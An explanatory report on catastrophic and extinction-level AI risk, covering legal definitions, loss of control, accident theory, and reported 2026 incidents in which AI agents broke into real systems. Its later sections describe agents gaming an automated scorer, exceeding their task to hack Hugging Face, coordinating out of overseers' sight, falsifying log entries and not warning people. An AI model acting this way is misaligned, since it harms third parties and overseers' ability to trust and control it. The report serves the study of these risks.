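# Catastrophic and extinction-level risk from advanced AI, and what company leaders have said about it

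## What do "catastrophic" and "extinction-level" risk from AI mean?

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that AI systems cause harm on a very large scale, such as many deaths or very large economic loss, from which humanity could still recover. Extinction risk is the chance that every human dies. Existential risk includes both extinction risk and the chance that humanity permanently loses its prospects, for instance through a lasting loss of control to AI systems.

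Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised this worry long before anyone could build a machine it might apply to. Recent progress in AI has revived it, and experts disagree about it. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, write that some researchers find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others argue that AI systems will never develop the abilities needed to cause such outcomes, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior first. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among several hundred people in the field who signed a statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority, according to the report's first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

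### From a serious incident to extinction

The least severe events on the scale are serious incidents, which injure or kill a few people. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) lists several kinds that developers must report, including the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) if it leads to injury or death. A catastrophe is much larger but can still be local. An example would be an AI system shutting down a region's power grid in midwinter and causing several hundred deaths.

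Researchers have not agreed on how much harm an event must do to count as a global catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh's (2025) review, *Extinction of the human species*, cites one proposed threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and another of killing 10% of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 17 million and 100 million people, roughly 1–5% of everyone alive, so it would count as a global catastrophe under the first threshold but not the second.

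To cause extinction, a disaster would have to reach virtually all humans, in every environment they inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. ÓhÉigeartaigh's clearest natural candidate is an asteroid ten kilometers across, like the one that struck 66 million years ago, though some scholars expect that a few human populations would survive even that.

Existential catastrophe covers extinction and some disasters that humanity survives. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most people who live afterwards have bad lives.

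Extinction is given its own word even though the death of 99% of humanity would already be worse than anything in history. The usual reason comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom (2013) quotes at length in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because the survivors of the 99% war could start again and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps a billion years. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is bigger. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, at about a century each, extinction would prevent about 10^16 lives.

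That arithmetic depends on the contested premise that lives which would never begin count as a loss. Greaves points out that the conclusion follows naturally if the value of the world is the sum of everyone's welfare, but much less clearly if what matters is how things go for particular people. Even someone who rejects the premise has a reason to distinguish catastrophe from extinction, because survivors of a catastrophe can rebuild and change the rules.

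### The threshold in California law

SB 53, which the governor approved on September 29, 2025, contains one of the few legal definitions of catastrophic risk from AI. Under the statute it is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on or use of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results in a single incident:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or
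- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, information already available elsewhere in much the same form, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

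An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, rather than more than 50, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. Serious injuries count the same as deaths, so an incident that seriously injures 51 people and kills no one meets the current threshold.

All of this is far below extinction. More than eight billion people are alive, so an event at California's threshold would have to happen about 160 million times to kill everyone. Even the lower of the two proposed thresholds for a global catastrophe, 10 million deaths, is 200,000 times higher than California's. Academic usage is closer to the global figure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives "several million fatalities" as an example of catastrophic harm and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk.

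The California law's definition of "catastrophic risk" sets a minimum level of harm but no maximum, so it covers a single incident that kills 51 people as well as one that kills everyone. When a company publishes an assessment of "catastrophic risk" under the law, a reader can't tell from the phrase alone whether the company has looked at anything near extinction.

### How an existential catastrophe can leave people alive

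Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people have no clear way to regain control. It is not necessarily a disaster. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 compares it to computer viruses, which have long spread in huge numbers, almost irreversibly, without bringing down the internet.

The difference is how much harm follows and whether anyone can undo it. Bengio and colleagues limit the term "loss of control" to cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its classification on the distinction between the two. People recover in the first case, but in the second the world stays indefinitely in whatever state it has reached, which might be extinction, a dystopia, or a tolerable life in which humans no longer decide anything important. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025)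 similarly distinguishes "bounded" from "strict" loss of control, with existential catastrophe as the dividing point.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for the case in which people survive. They must lose effective influence over their future, and they must permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. People could still hold formal authority under these conditions. For example, a parliament might still meet and vote while AI systems ran the economy, the courts and the army, but its decisions wouldn't change what those systems did. This could happen without a great disaster, since institutions could hand over their functions gradually. Even complete automation wouldn't meet the conditions if people could still reverse it.

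Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes, only one of which is extinction. In the other three, humanity survives but never reaches a high level of technology (permanent stagnation), reaches it in a form that is dismal and irreparable (flawed realization), or reaches it with good prospects but then permanently ruins them (subsequent ruination). A permanent loss of control to highly advanced AI would most naturally count as flawed realization.

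Greaves points out that if an existential catastrophe has to be permanent, nobody can ever be certain that one has happened. Someone writing a year after a worldwide takeover could think it very likely to last forever and still be wrong. So Greaves explores definitions based on expected value, meaning how much an event reduces what people could reasonably hope for at the time. US federal law avoids the problem by defining existential risk more narrowly. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines it as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", which leaves out permanent disempowerment. An official who follows the statute and a philosopher who follows Bostrom could therefore disagree about whether existential risk includes a world of powerless survivors.

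### Accidents, misuse and slow structural harm

The same death toll can result from an accident, misuse or structural harm. In an accident, nobody intends the harm, but a system malfunctions or does something its makers never wanted. In misuse, someone deliberately uses AI to do harm, as when a terrorist uses a model to design a pathogen. Structural harm comes from the way many people and institutions use AI at once, and often no single failure explains it. Chin gives the example of a tightly optimized supply chain that collapses when one small disruption sets off feedback loops. Bengio and colleagues describe a slower version, "passive" loss of control, in which society relies on AI for so many decisions that humans gradually lose control.

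Accidents are the main concern here. They include the case that worries many researchers most, in which an AI system works against human control without being told to. The behavior might look deliberate, but it is an accident in the sense that the system's builders did not intend it. The categories can overlap. Loss of control is misuse if someone instructed the system to escape oversight, and competition between companies, a structural risk, can push them to cut the precautions that prevent accidents.

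### Frontier models, agents and superintelligence

General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of task, and the most capable ones at a given time are called frontier models. California law uses computing power as a stand-in for capability, so a model counts if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. A developer with more efficient methods could train a leading model with fewer operations than that. The legislature seems to have expected this, since the statute requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any needed changes to the definition by January 1, 2027, and every year after that (AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53*, 2025).

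An agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps by acting on computers or in the world, with little or no human supervision. For example, a system acts as an agent when it compares flights, books one and fixes the booking when the payment fails, but not when it only answers a question about flights.

Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues describe a harmless example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned to go to that location, which looked the same as going for the coin during training.

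Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. The fear is that this cycle could move too fast for people to follow or stop. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Some definitions are stricter. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, reserves the term for AI that can do any cognitive work "far beyond human level".

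In late 2026, frontier models work as agents on long software tasks with little supervision, find weaknesses in computer systems, and speed up AI research itself. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* calls the past year's gains in all three areas "breathtaking". Because of these gains, Bengio and colleagues' finding that agents reliably fail on longer tasks is out of date. Their evidence ends before December 2025. No public model is a superintelligence yet.

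### What p(doom) leaves out

People who discuss these risks often state their "p(doom)", the probability they give to AI leading to extinction or a comparable disaster. The term began as insiders' shorthand, and people often use it without defining it. Axios calls "doom" a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, and the statements it collects differ widely.

| Person | Chance stated | Outcome | Time span | Condition |
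|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, alignment researcher at Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction | next decade | none |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | none | none |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | none |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board member | no figure ("I expect") | permanent loss of control, after which "most people could die" | none | superintelligence built without more robust alignment |

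Amodei's 25% is the highest figure in the table, but it may not reflect the most pessimistic view, because things could go really, really badly without human extinction. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of 10–20% were typical for total existential risk this century. Hinton gives the same range, but the estimates Bostrom described cover every cause, from engineered disease to nanotechnology, and include outcomes with survivors.

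The time period matters as much. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years might be nearly all of the danger, if the next decade is the critical one. If the danger instead continued at the same rate, the total risk over five decades would be about 41% (1 − 0.9^5). Hubinger's figure is compatible with both possibilities, and Hinton's has no end date.

Then there are the conditions. Write S for "someone builds superintelligence by 2036" and D for "AI causes human extinction by then". The rules of probability give

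P(D) = P(S) × P(D given S) + P(not S) × P(D given not S).

Suppose a researcher gives S a 50% chance, puts extinction at 20% if S happens, and ignores the chance of extinction without S. Then P(D) is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. That researcher could honestly give a p(doom) of either 10%, the overall risk, or 20%, the risk if S happens. Christiano's statement also assumes that alignment methods stay about as weak as they are. Someone who expects them to improve, or expects governments to step in, could agree with the statement and still have a low p(doom).

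Even a fully specified figure can't be measured the way an aircraft engine's failure rate can, because there is no record of past superintelligences to draw on. Bostrom treats such probabilities as the degree of belief a reasonable person should have on present evidence. He gives the example of a cave that may or may not have a hungry lion in it. Until you can tell whether it does, the cave is unsafe for you to enter, even if it is empty.

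## How could an accident with advanced AI become a catastrophe?

An accident with advanced AI could become a catastrophe if a flaw in one system got past several layers of protection. This can happen in six steps. Training rewards something the developers didn't intend, and the system then gains skill and access. Many copies of it act at machine speed, and their overseers notice late. Systems that depend on one another fail together, and nobody can undo the damage. Preventing any one of these steps usually means a smaller accident or none.

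For example, an electricity company might train an AI agent to manage the maintenance of its network, and reward the agent for keeping the number of recorded serious faults low.

### A wrong goal and growing access

The agent can lower that number by getting equipment repaired, as the company wants, or by recording serious faults as minor ones. If both earn the same reward, training may produce either habit. Game-playing agents have gone wrong this way. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mention a boat-racing agent. It learned to circle one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points, and never headed for the finish line.

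Tests miss such a flaw when the good habit and the bad one produce the same behavior under test conditions. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe two versions of the flaw. Developers may unknowingly specify the wrong reward, or they may specify the right one and the model may still learn to pursue something else. A harder case is an AI that recognizes it is being evaluated and behaves well for that reason. Developers can stop the chain here with tests in which the intended goal and the wrong one lead to different behavior. The electricity company, for example, could send engineers to inspect a random sample of equipment and compare their findings with the agent's records.

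An agent with a wrong goal can do little harm while its powers are limited. But if it seems to perform well for a few months, the company may let it do more, such as scheduling repair crews and later switching power lines on and off. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process at Boeing with the 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software, which could push the nose down, began as a minor system for rare, steep climbs. Boeing gradually gave it more authority and made it depend on a single sensor, and judged each change acceptable. Faulty sensor data then led the software to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and both crashed.

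According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), Boeing had told regulators that the system's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, but the version in the 737 MAX differed in important ways. A good record in one job is weak evidence about performance in another. Improving an AI agent's capability also does not automatically improve its reliability, which includes behaving the same way on repeated runs and recognizing when failure is likely, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

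The standard protection is "least privilege", a computer security principle that each system should have only the access its task needs. An agent that can write maintenance records but can't switch power lines couldn't black out a city by itself, though it could still cause maintenance to be neglected.

### Many copies at machine speed

On May 6, 2010, US share indices plunged and rebounded in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. A single large sell order had triggered further selling by high-frequency trading algorithms. Chin uses this "Flash Crash" to show that automation can spread for years and then produce a crisis within minutes. Nobody died and prices recovered, so the crash is better evidence of how quickly an automated system can fail than of how much harm it can do.

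People can't stop a failure that is over before they understand it. For such accidents, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that engineers install beforehand, like trading halts on stock exchanges or emergency shutdowns in nuclear reactors. These work when cutting the connection between systems stops the harm, but they are less suited to an AI system that is working against its overseers, since it may adapt to the response.

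The number of copies matters as well as their speed. Suppose AI agents carry out a billion runs a year, where a run is one task from start to finish. Suppose also that one run in a million involves serious misbehavior, and that monitoring catches 99% of those cases. The number that get through each year is

1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 × (1 − 0.99) = 1,000 × 0.01 = 10.

As a hypothetical example, if AI agents carried out a billion runs a year and each had a one-in-100-million chance of a serious failure that monitoring missed, about ten such failures would happen every year. Those ten might not kill anyone. But with ten times as many runs there would be about 100, unless the agents or the monitoring improved.

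The average of ten also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Different people tend to make different mistakes, but copies of one model share the same weights, so a situation that misleads one copy will probably mislead the rest. A monitor that catches 99% of cases could have a separate 1% chance of missing each one. It could also catch everything in 99 years out of 100, then miss all 1,000 cases in the remaining year because a new kind of failure appears that it can't recognize.

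| | Separate misses | One shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Average uncaught failures a year | 10 | 10 |
| Typical year | about 10 | 0 |
| Worst year in a hundred | about 18 | 1,000 |

Both columns total about 1,000 uncaught failures in a century, but the shared flaw is worse because its failures happen at the same time. A country that can repair ten damaged power stations a year may be unable to repair 1,000 at once. At a billion runs a year, about 32 runs start every second, so a fault that affected every copy could produce 1,000 bad runs in about half a minute.

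The shared flaw is also harder to notice before it causes a failure. A company with the blind spot has about a 90% chance (0.99^10) of going ten years without an uncaught failure, and it could easily take that record as proof of safety. To protect against shared flaws, developers can release a model to a few users first, use different models for different jobs, and build monitors that don't have the same weaknesses as the systems they watch.

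### Why overseers notice late

In the electricity company, managers see the number of serious faults fall every month. Repair crews find equipment in worse condition than the records show, but they report to another department, so the information needed to catch the problem does not reach anyone with the authority to act.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the way organizations get used to warning signs "the normalization of deviance", based on her study of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's boosters, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Eventually, people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was unsafe, rather than others having to prove it was safe. On the night before the January 1986 launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued for a delay because temperatures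 were forecast to fall below freezing. Managers overruled them, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are vulnerable to the same drift. Each model that a company releases without disaster becomes the standard for the next, and safety staff may document a problem without having the power to delay a release. The argument is an analogy with three disasters chosen because they are so well documented, so it can explain how the drift works but not how often it leads to disaster. The remedies that follow from it are fairly concrete: safety teams that product managers can't overrule, written answers to every safety objection, and outside investigators who publish their findings.

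Finding the false records may not be enough to solve the problem, because the electricity company may by then have let go of the staff who used to do the work. Barrett and colleagues list this kind of dependence as one route to loss of control, in which people know they should switch a system off but are unwilling to accept the consequences.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, partly in response to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, leaving operators little chance to intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal",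 even if they are rare, because they come from the nature of the system.

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve in the reactor system at Three Mile Island stuck open. The operators' instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, so they could not tell what was happening inside the reactor. They had trained for the faults they expected and had never practiced this combination. They made important decisions based on a mistaken understanding of the plant's condition, and part of the reactor core melted.

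Adding safety devices reduces risk less than it seems to. Kroll and colleagues describe how organizations multiply the small failure probabilities of separate parts, get a tiny number and ignore the risk. Suppose a company runs three monitors and each misses 1% of misbehavior. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss the same case one time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot they all share, they fail together at least 0.5% of the time, or 5,000 times as often. An accident can also happen when every part works as specified, and calculations based on part failures omit such accidents.

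Perrow also saw a dilemma for managers, because complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled ones need central command and drilled responses. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) repeats his conclusion that large organizations can't be both centralized and decentralized, and adds that giving AI a broader role makes a system harder for its operators to understand. A 2018 paper by Maas, summarized in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), argues that even narrow AI is prone to normal accidents, partly because of its opacity, the speed at which systems interact, and competition between developers.

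In the hypothetical case, neglected power lines start to fail during a cold spell. AI agents at neighboring companies respond by holding back power for their own customers, as their designers intended, which makes the shortage worse. Phone masts and water pumps then lose electricity, and repair crews can't coordinate. Operators can stop the failure from spreading by keeping spare capacity and manual controls, and by splitting the network into sections so that a failure in one does not bring down the others.

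Researchers disagree about whether such accidents are inevitable. Perrow did not count every disaster as a normal accident. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that he blamed Challenger, the gas leak at Bhopal and the explosion at Chernobyl on serious management failures. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied organizations that run dangerous technology with few accidents. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), Dietterich concludes from that work that people and AI in high-risk settings must together be as reliable as those organizations. A good safety record can't easily refute Perrow's theory, because the theory gives no date by which an accident must happen.

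### Damage that nobody can undo

If an agent corrupts a database, the database's owner can restore a backup, but there is no backup for people who freeze to death or large equipment that burns out. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest designing automated systems so that people can reverse their actions wherever possible. When an action can't be reversed, requiring a delay or human approval beforehand could prevent some of the harm.

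Cutting off networks or electricity to contain an AI system could itself break supply chains and stop life-support equipment, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. If officials then restore service before removing the cause, the incident can start again. Backup power and stocks of food and medicine make a shutdown less harmful, which makes officials more willing to order one. A blackout across a continent would still leave most of humanity alive, so it would not cause extinction on its own.

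### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a different account of accidents, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, a system is safe as long as a controller keeps it within certain limits, and an accident happens when that control fails. The controller might be a thermostat, a pilot or a government department. It must be able to observe the system, understand how it works, decide what to do and act.

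STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is the method that goes with the theory. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They draw the control loops, look for actions that could be unsafe, and ask what might cause each one. An action can be unsafe in four ways, which for the electricity agent's off switch would look like this:

- Nobody presses it when the agent is doing harm.
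- Someone presses it when the agent is working properly and the network needs it.
- Someone presses it too late.
- Someone presses it in time but turns the agent back on too soon.

Barrett and colleagues applied this way of thinking to a simple loop in which people oversee a working system that contains an AI. They asked how the AI's presence could make each part of the loop fail, and listed the causes in a table they call preliminary. Some causes lie with the overseers, who may lack adequate safety rules, react too slowly, or relax their rules after a quiet period that was only luck. Overseers can also be wrong about what the AI is pursuing or what it can do. If they overestimate it, they may rely on it for work it can't handle. The AI itself may follow instructions only when they fit its own goals, or send back false information.

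They tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads chat messages and flags bomb threats. In one scenario, the agent's earlier training taught it to value privacy, so it doesn't flag a message when doing so would identify someone. In another, the agent discovers patterns that predict threats better than the agency's list of keywords and starts to ignore the list. A human checker sees unflagged messages that contain the keywords, assumes the agent is failing and orders it back to the list. The agency is now more likely to miss a bomb, although the checker was trying to make the system safer. An inspection for broken parts alone would probably miss this problem.

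The table was easy to use, and many of its rows fitted the case. This is modest support for the method, because the same team built the table and invented the case, and did not compare the method with any other. The study produced no failure rates and left out groups of interacting agents, the managers and regulators above the overseers, and AI that improves itself, all of which matter a great deal for a catastrophe. It is unclear whether the method would work for superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues think that even if it wouldn't, designers who can't draw a control loop that would work will have learned that they should not build the system.

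Perrow's theory gives a reason to avoid some systems altogether, while engineers can use Leveson's to find and repair weak controls. Neither requires believing in extinction risk. Kroll and colleagues draw on both theories and reject talk of existential risk from AI, which they think distracts from how harm arises in real systems.

Unlike a reactor or an aircraft, an AI system can act on the people and institutions that are supposed to control it, as *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay named after Leveson's book, points out. It might influence lawmakers or sabotage research, for example. Each loss of oversight could then make the next one easier.

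### Less time to correct mistakes

Recursive self-improvement would increase the risk at every step from accident to catastrophe simultaneously. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that many people who work on AI or AI safety think such self-improvement is likely to begin within a few years.

Suppose developers need six months to notice a flaw, find its cause and fix it. If a new model takes a year to build, they finish before the next one is ready. If AI systems cut that time to a month, six more models will exist by the time they fix the flaw, and the flawed model may have helped design both those models and the tests they passed. Fewer people would also be involved. *Engineering a Safer World* notes that automating research means fewer potential whistleblowers and less scrutiny inside the company.

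Narayanan doubts that this loop will fully close soon. In a 2026 comment on Anthropic's figures for automation in its own research, he noted that the highest level, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at 0%. He expects people to remain necessary for work that is hard to specify, and he thinks this is good because it gives them chances to check what AI is doing. But he accepts that a fully closed loop could end human control, and he thinks regulating it would be better than limiting computing power. Keeping people at fixed checkpoints would slow the loop down, so a company racing its competitors might remove them.

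### The case for ordinary engineering

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that ordinary methods can contain failures like these. They expect AI to spread slowly through important work, as earlier technologies did, and organizations to demand good performance in minor jobs before trusting a system with major ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of a factory. Engineers can add fail-safes, circuit breakers, backup components and tight limits on access. A company with a poor safety record may also lose its market, as the self-driving car company Cruise did after regulators revoked its license.

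They called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They treated deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can test for. But their analysis left out military AI, and they accepted that one company could become so large that its failure would cause civilization to collapse.

This argument is strong for flaws that show up early and often, but weaker for rare ones. If a flaw appears in one run in a million, a trial of 10,000 runs has only about a 1% chance of revealing it. Small trials also can't reproduce every condition that a system will meet once many others depend on it. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects to the historical part of the case. It argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, they won't necessarily continue to resemble those of past technologies.

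Slow adoption does not protect against accidents that happen before release. During an evaluation in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. After this and similar incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised part of their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to the dangers of development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They think that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but that controlling more capable agents is not a solved problem.

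They kept the central claim that dangerous behavior will become visible while it is still fairly harmless. The 2026 incidents support this so far, since the agents were bad at hiding what they had done and did no serious harm. But those incidents can't show whether the pattern will hold for more capable agents, or for a flaw that stays hidden until many copies fail at once.

The engineering case also depends on people doing the necessary work. In another essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Kapoor and Narayanan say that they don't expect a smooth transition by default, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are among the systems that lack adequate defenses against AI-enabled cyberattacks. They also don't claim that their framework covers every future. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning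 researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that it holds "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement.

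## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show?

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Some agents identified their actions as outside their task but continued, and the companies took days or months to notice. No injuries were reported, and none of the incidents shows that AI could kill on a large scale.

The biggest incident, in July, had several features of the accident chain: a wrong goal, growing access, many copies acting together, and late detection.

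### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In early July, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent received software with a known weakness and had to use that weakness, and no other, to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

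Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. On July 8, one of them left a request for help in a software service that all the agents shared, and others replied. The agents then reached the internet, where they found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

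Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Before the report, the public had heard of only one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

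Most of what is known about the damage comes from OpenAI. The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials, read some private data and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI counted roughly 17,600 separate actions, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own network, and on July 19 they gained administrator control of a group of its research computers. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

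### Why the agents joined in

The agents gained nothing from the attack. Within hours of setting up the message board, they worked out how to calculate the flags. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got each flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

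Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents looking up answers. Wijk and colleagues' explanation is more worrying, because automated scorers are one of the main ways developers check what their models do.

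Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and concluded, "We should continue." A few refused. Of 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack began to spread, more than 90% joined in. That figure overstates how common the behavior was, because most of these agents had reached the board while looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and at most a few percent of them took part in the attack.

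No agent tried to warn a person. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that even considered it.

OpenAI traces the behavior partly to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar cheating more likely. In a training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that both this kind of cheating and unauthorized data sharing between agents became more common as training went on.

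The two reports seem to conflict over whether agents managed to falsify records of their actions. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These entries were all small tests and were easy to spot. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors rely on records other than those it gave the investigators. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer and showed little sign of trying to deceive people.

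METR took no payment for the investigation, apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but its independence had limits. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. The investigators couldn't run the research model. They had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyze most of it. They say they can't rule out that it misled them. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the findings about motives, which depend on an AI model's reading of the transcripts.

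### Missed warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff or monitoring systems picked up signs of trouble several times before the company understood what was happening.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
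| June 27 | An alert led staff to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken over the shared software service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual activity on the rebuilt service | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

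All of this comes from OpenAI, because METR's agreement with the company did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation had worked. The June 27 alert is the most telling entry because staff knew that agents in a hacking test were using an improvised message board, and the test kept running.

The last alert came eight days after the break-in. Hugging Face had already shut the agents out on July 13 and announced the attack on July 16. The attack had largely died down early on July 12, because many of the agents stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. OpenAI can't have stopped them in response, because it did not yet know about the attack.

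OpenAI says its current monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitors were not running on the July tests. But OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from this incident, so the result doesn't show how well they would catch a new kind of misbehavior.

### Break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models

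After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the runs involved three models and affected three organizations. The earliest cases dated from April, about three months before anyone noticed. The two organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed either.

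The tests told Claude to break into fictional companies and said it had no internet access. Because of a setup error between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing firm, it did have access. The three models reacted differently when they met signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional one, and reached several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it recognized that the system was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason.
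- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic sees this as mainly an operational failure, because the models had good reason to think they were in a simulation. That explanation fits the research model's behavior quite well, but it fits Opus 4.7's less well because Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that the target was real. Anthropic also notes that the newest model behaved best, but warns against concluding much from three cases that were not a controlled comparison.

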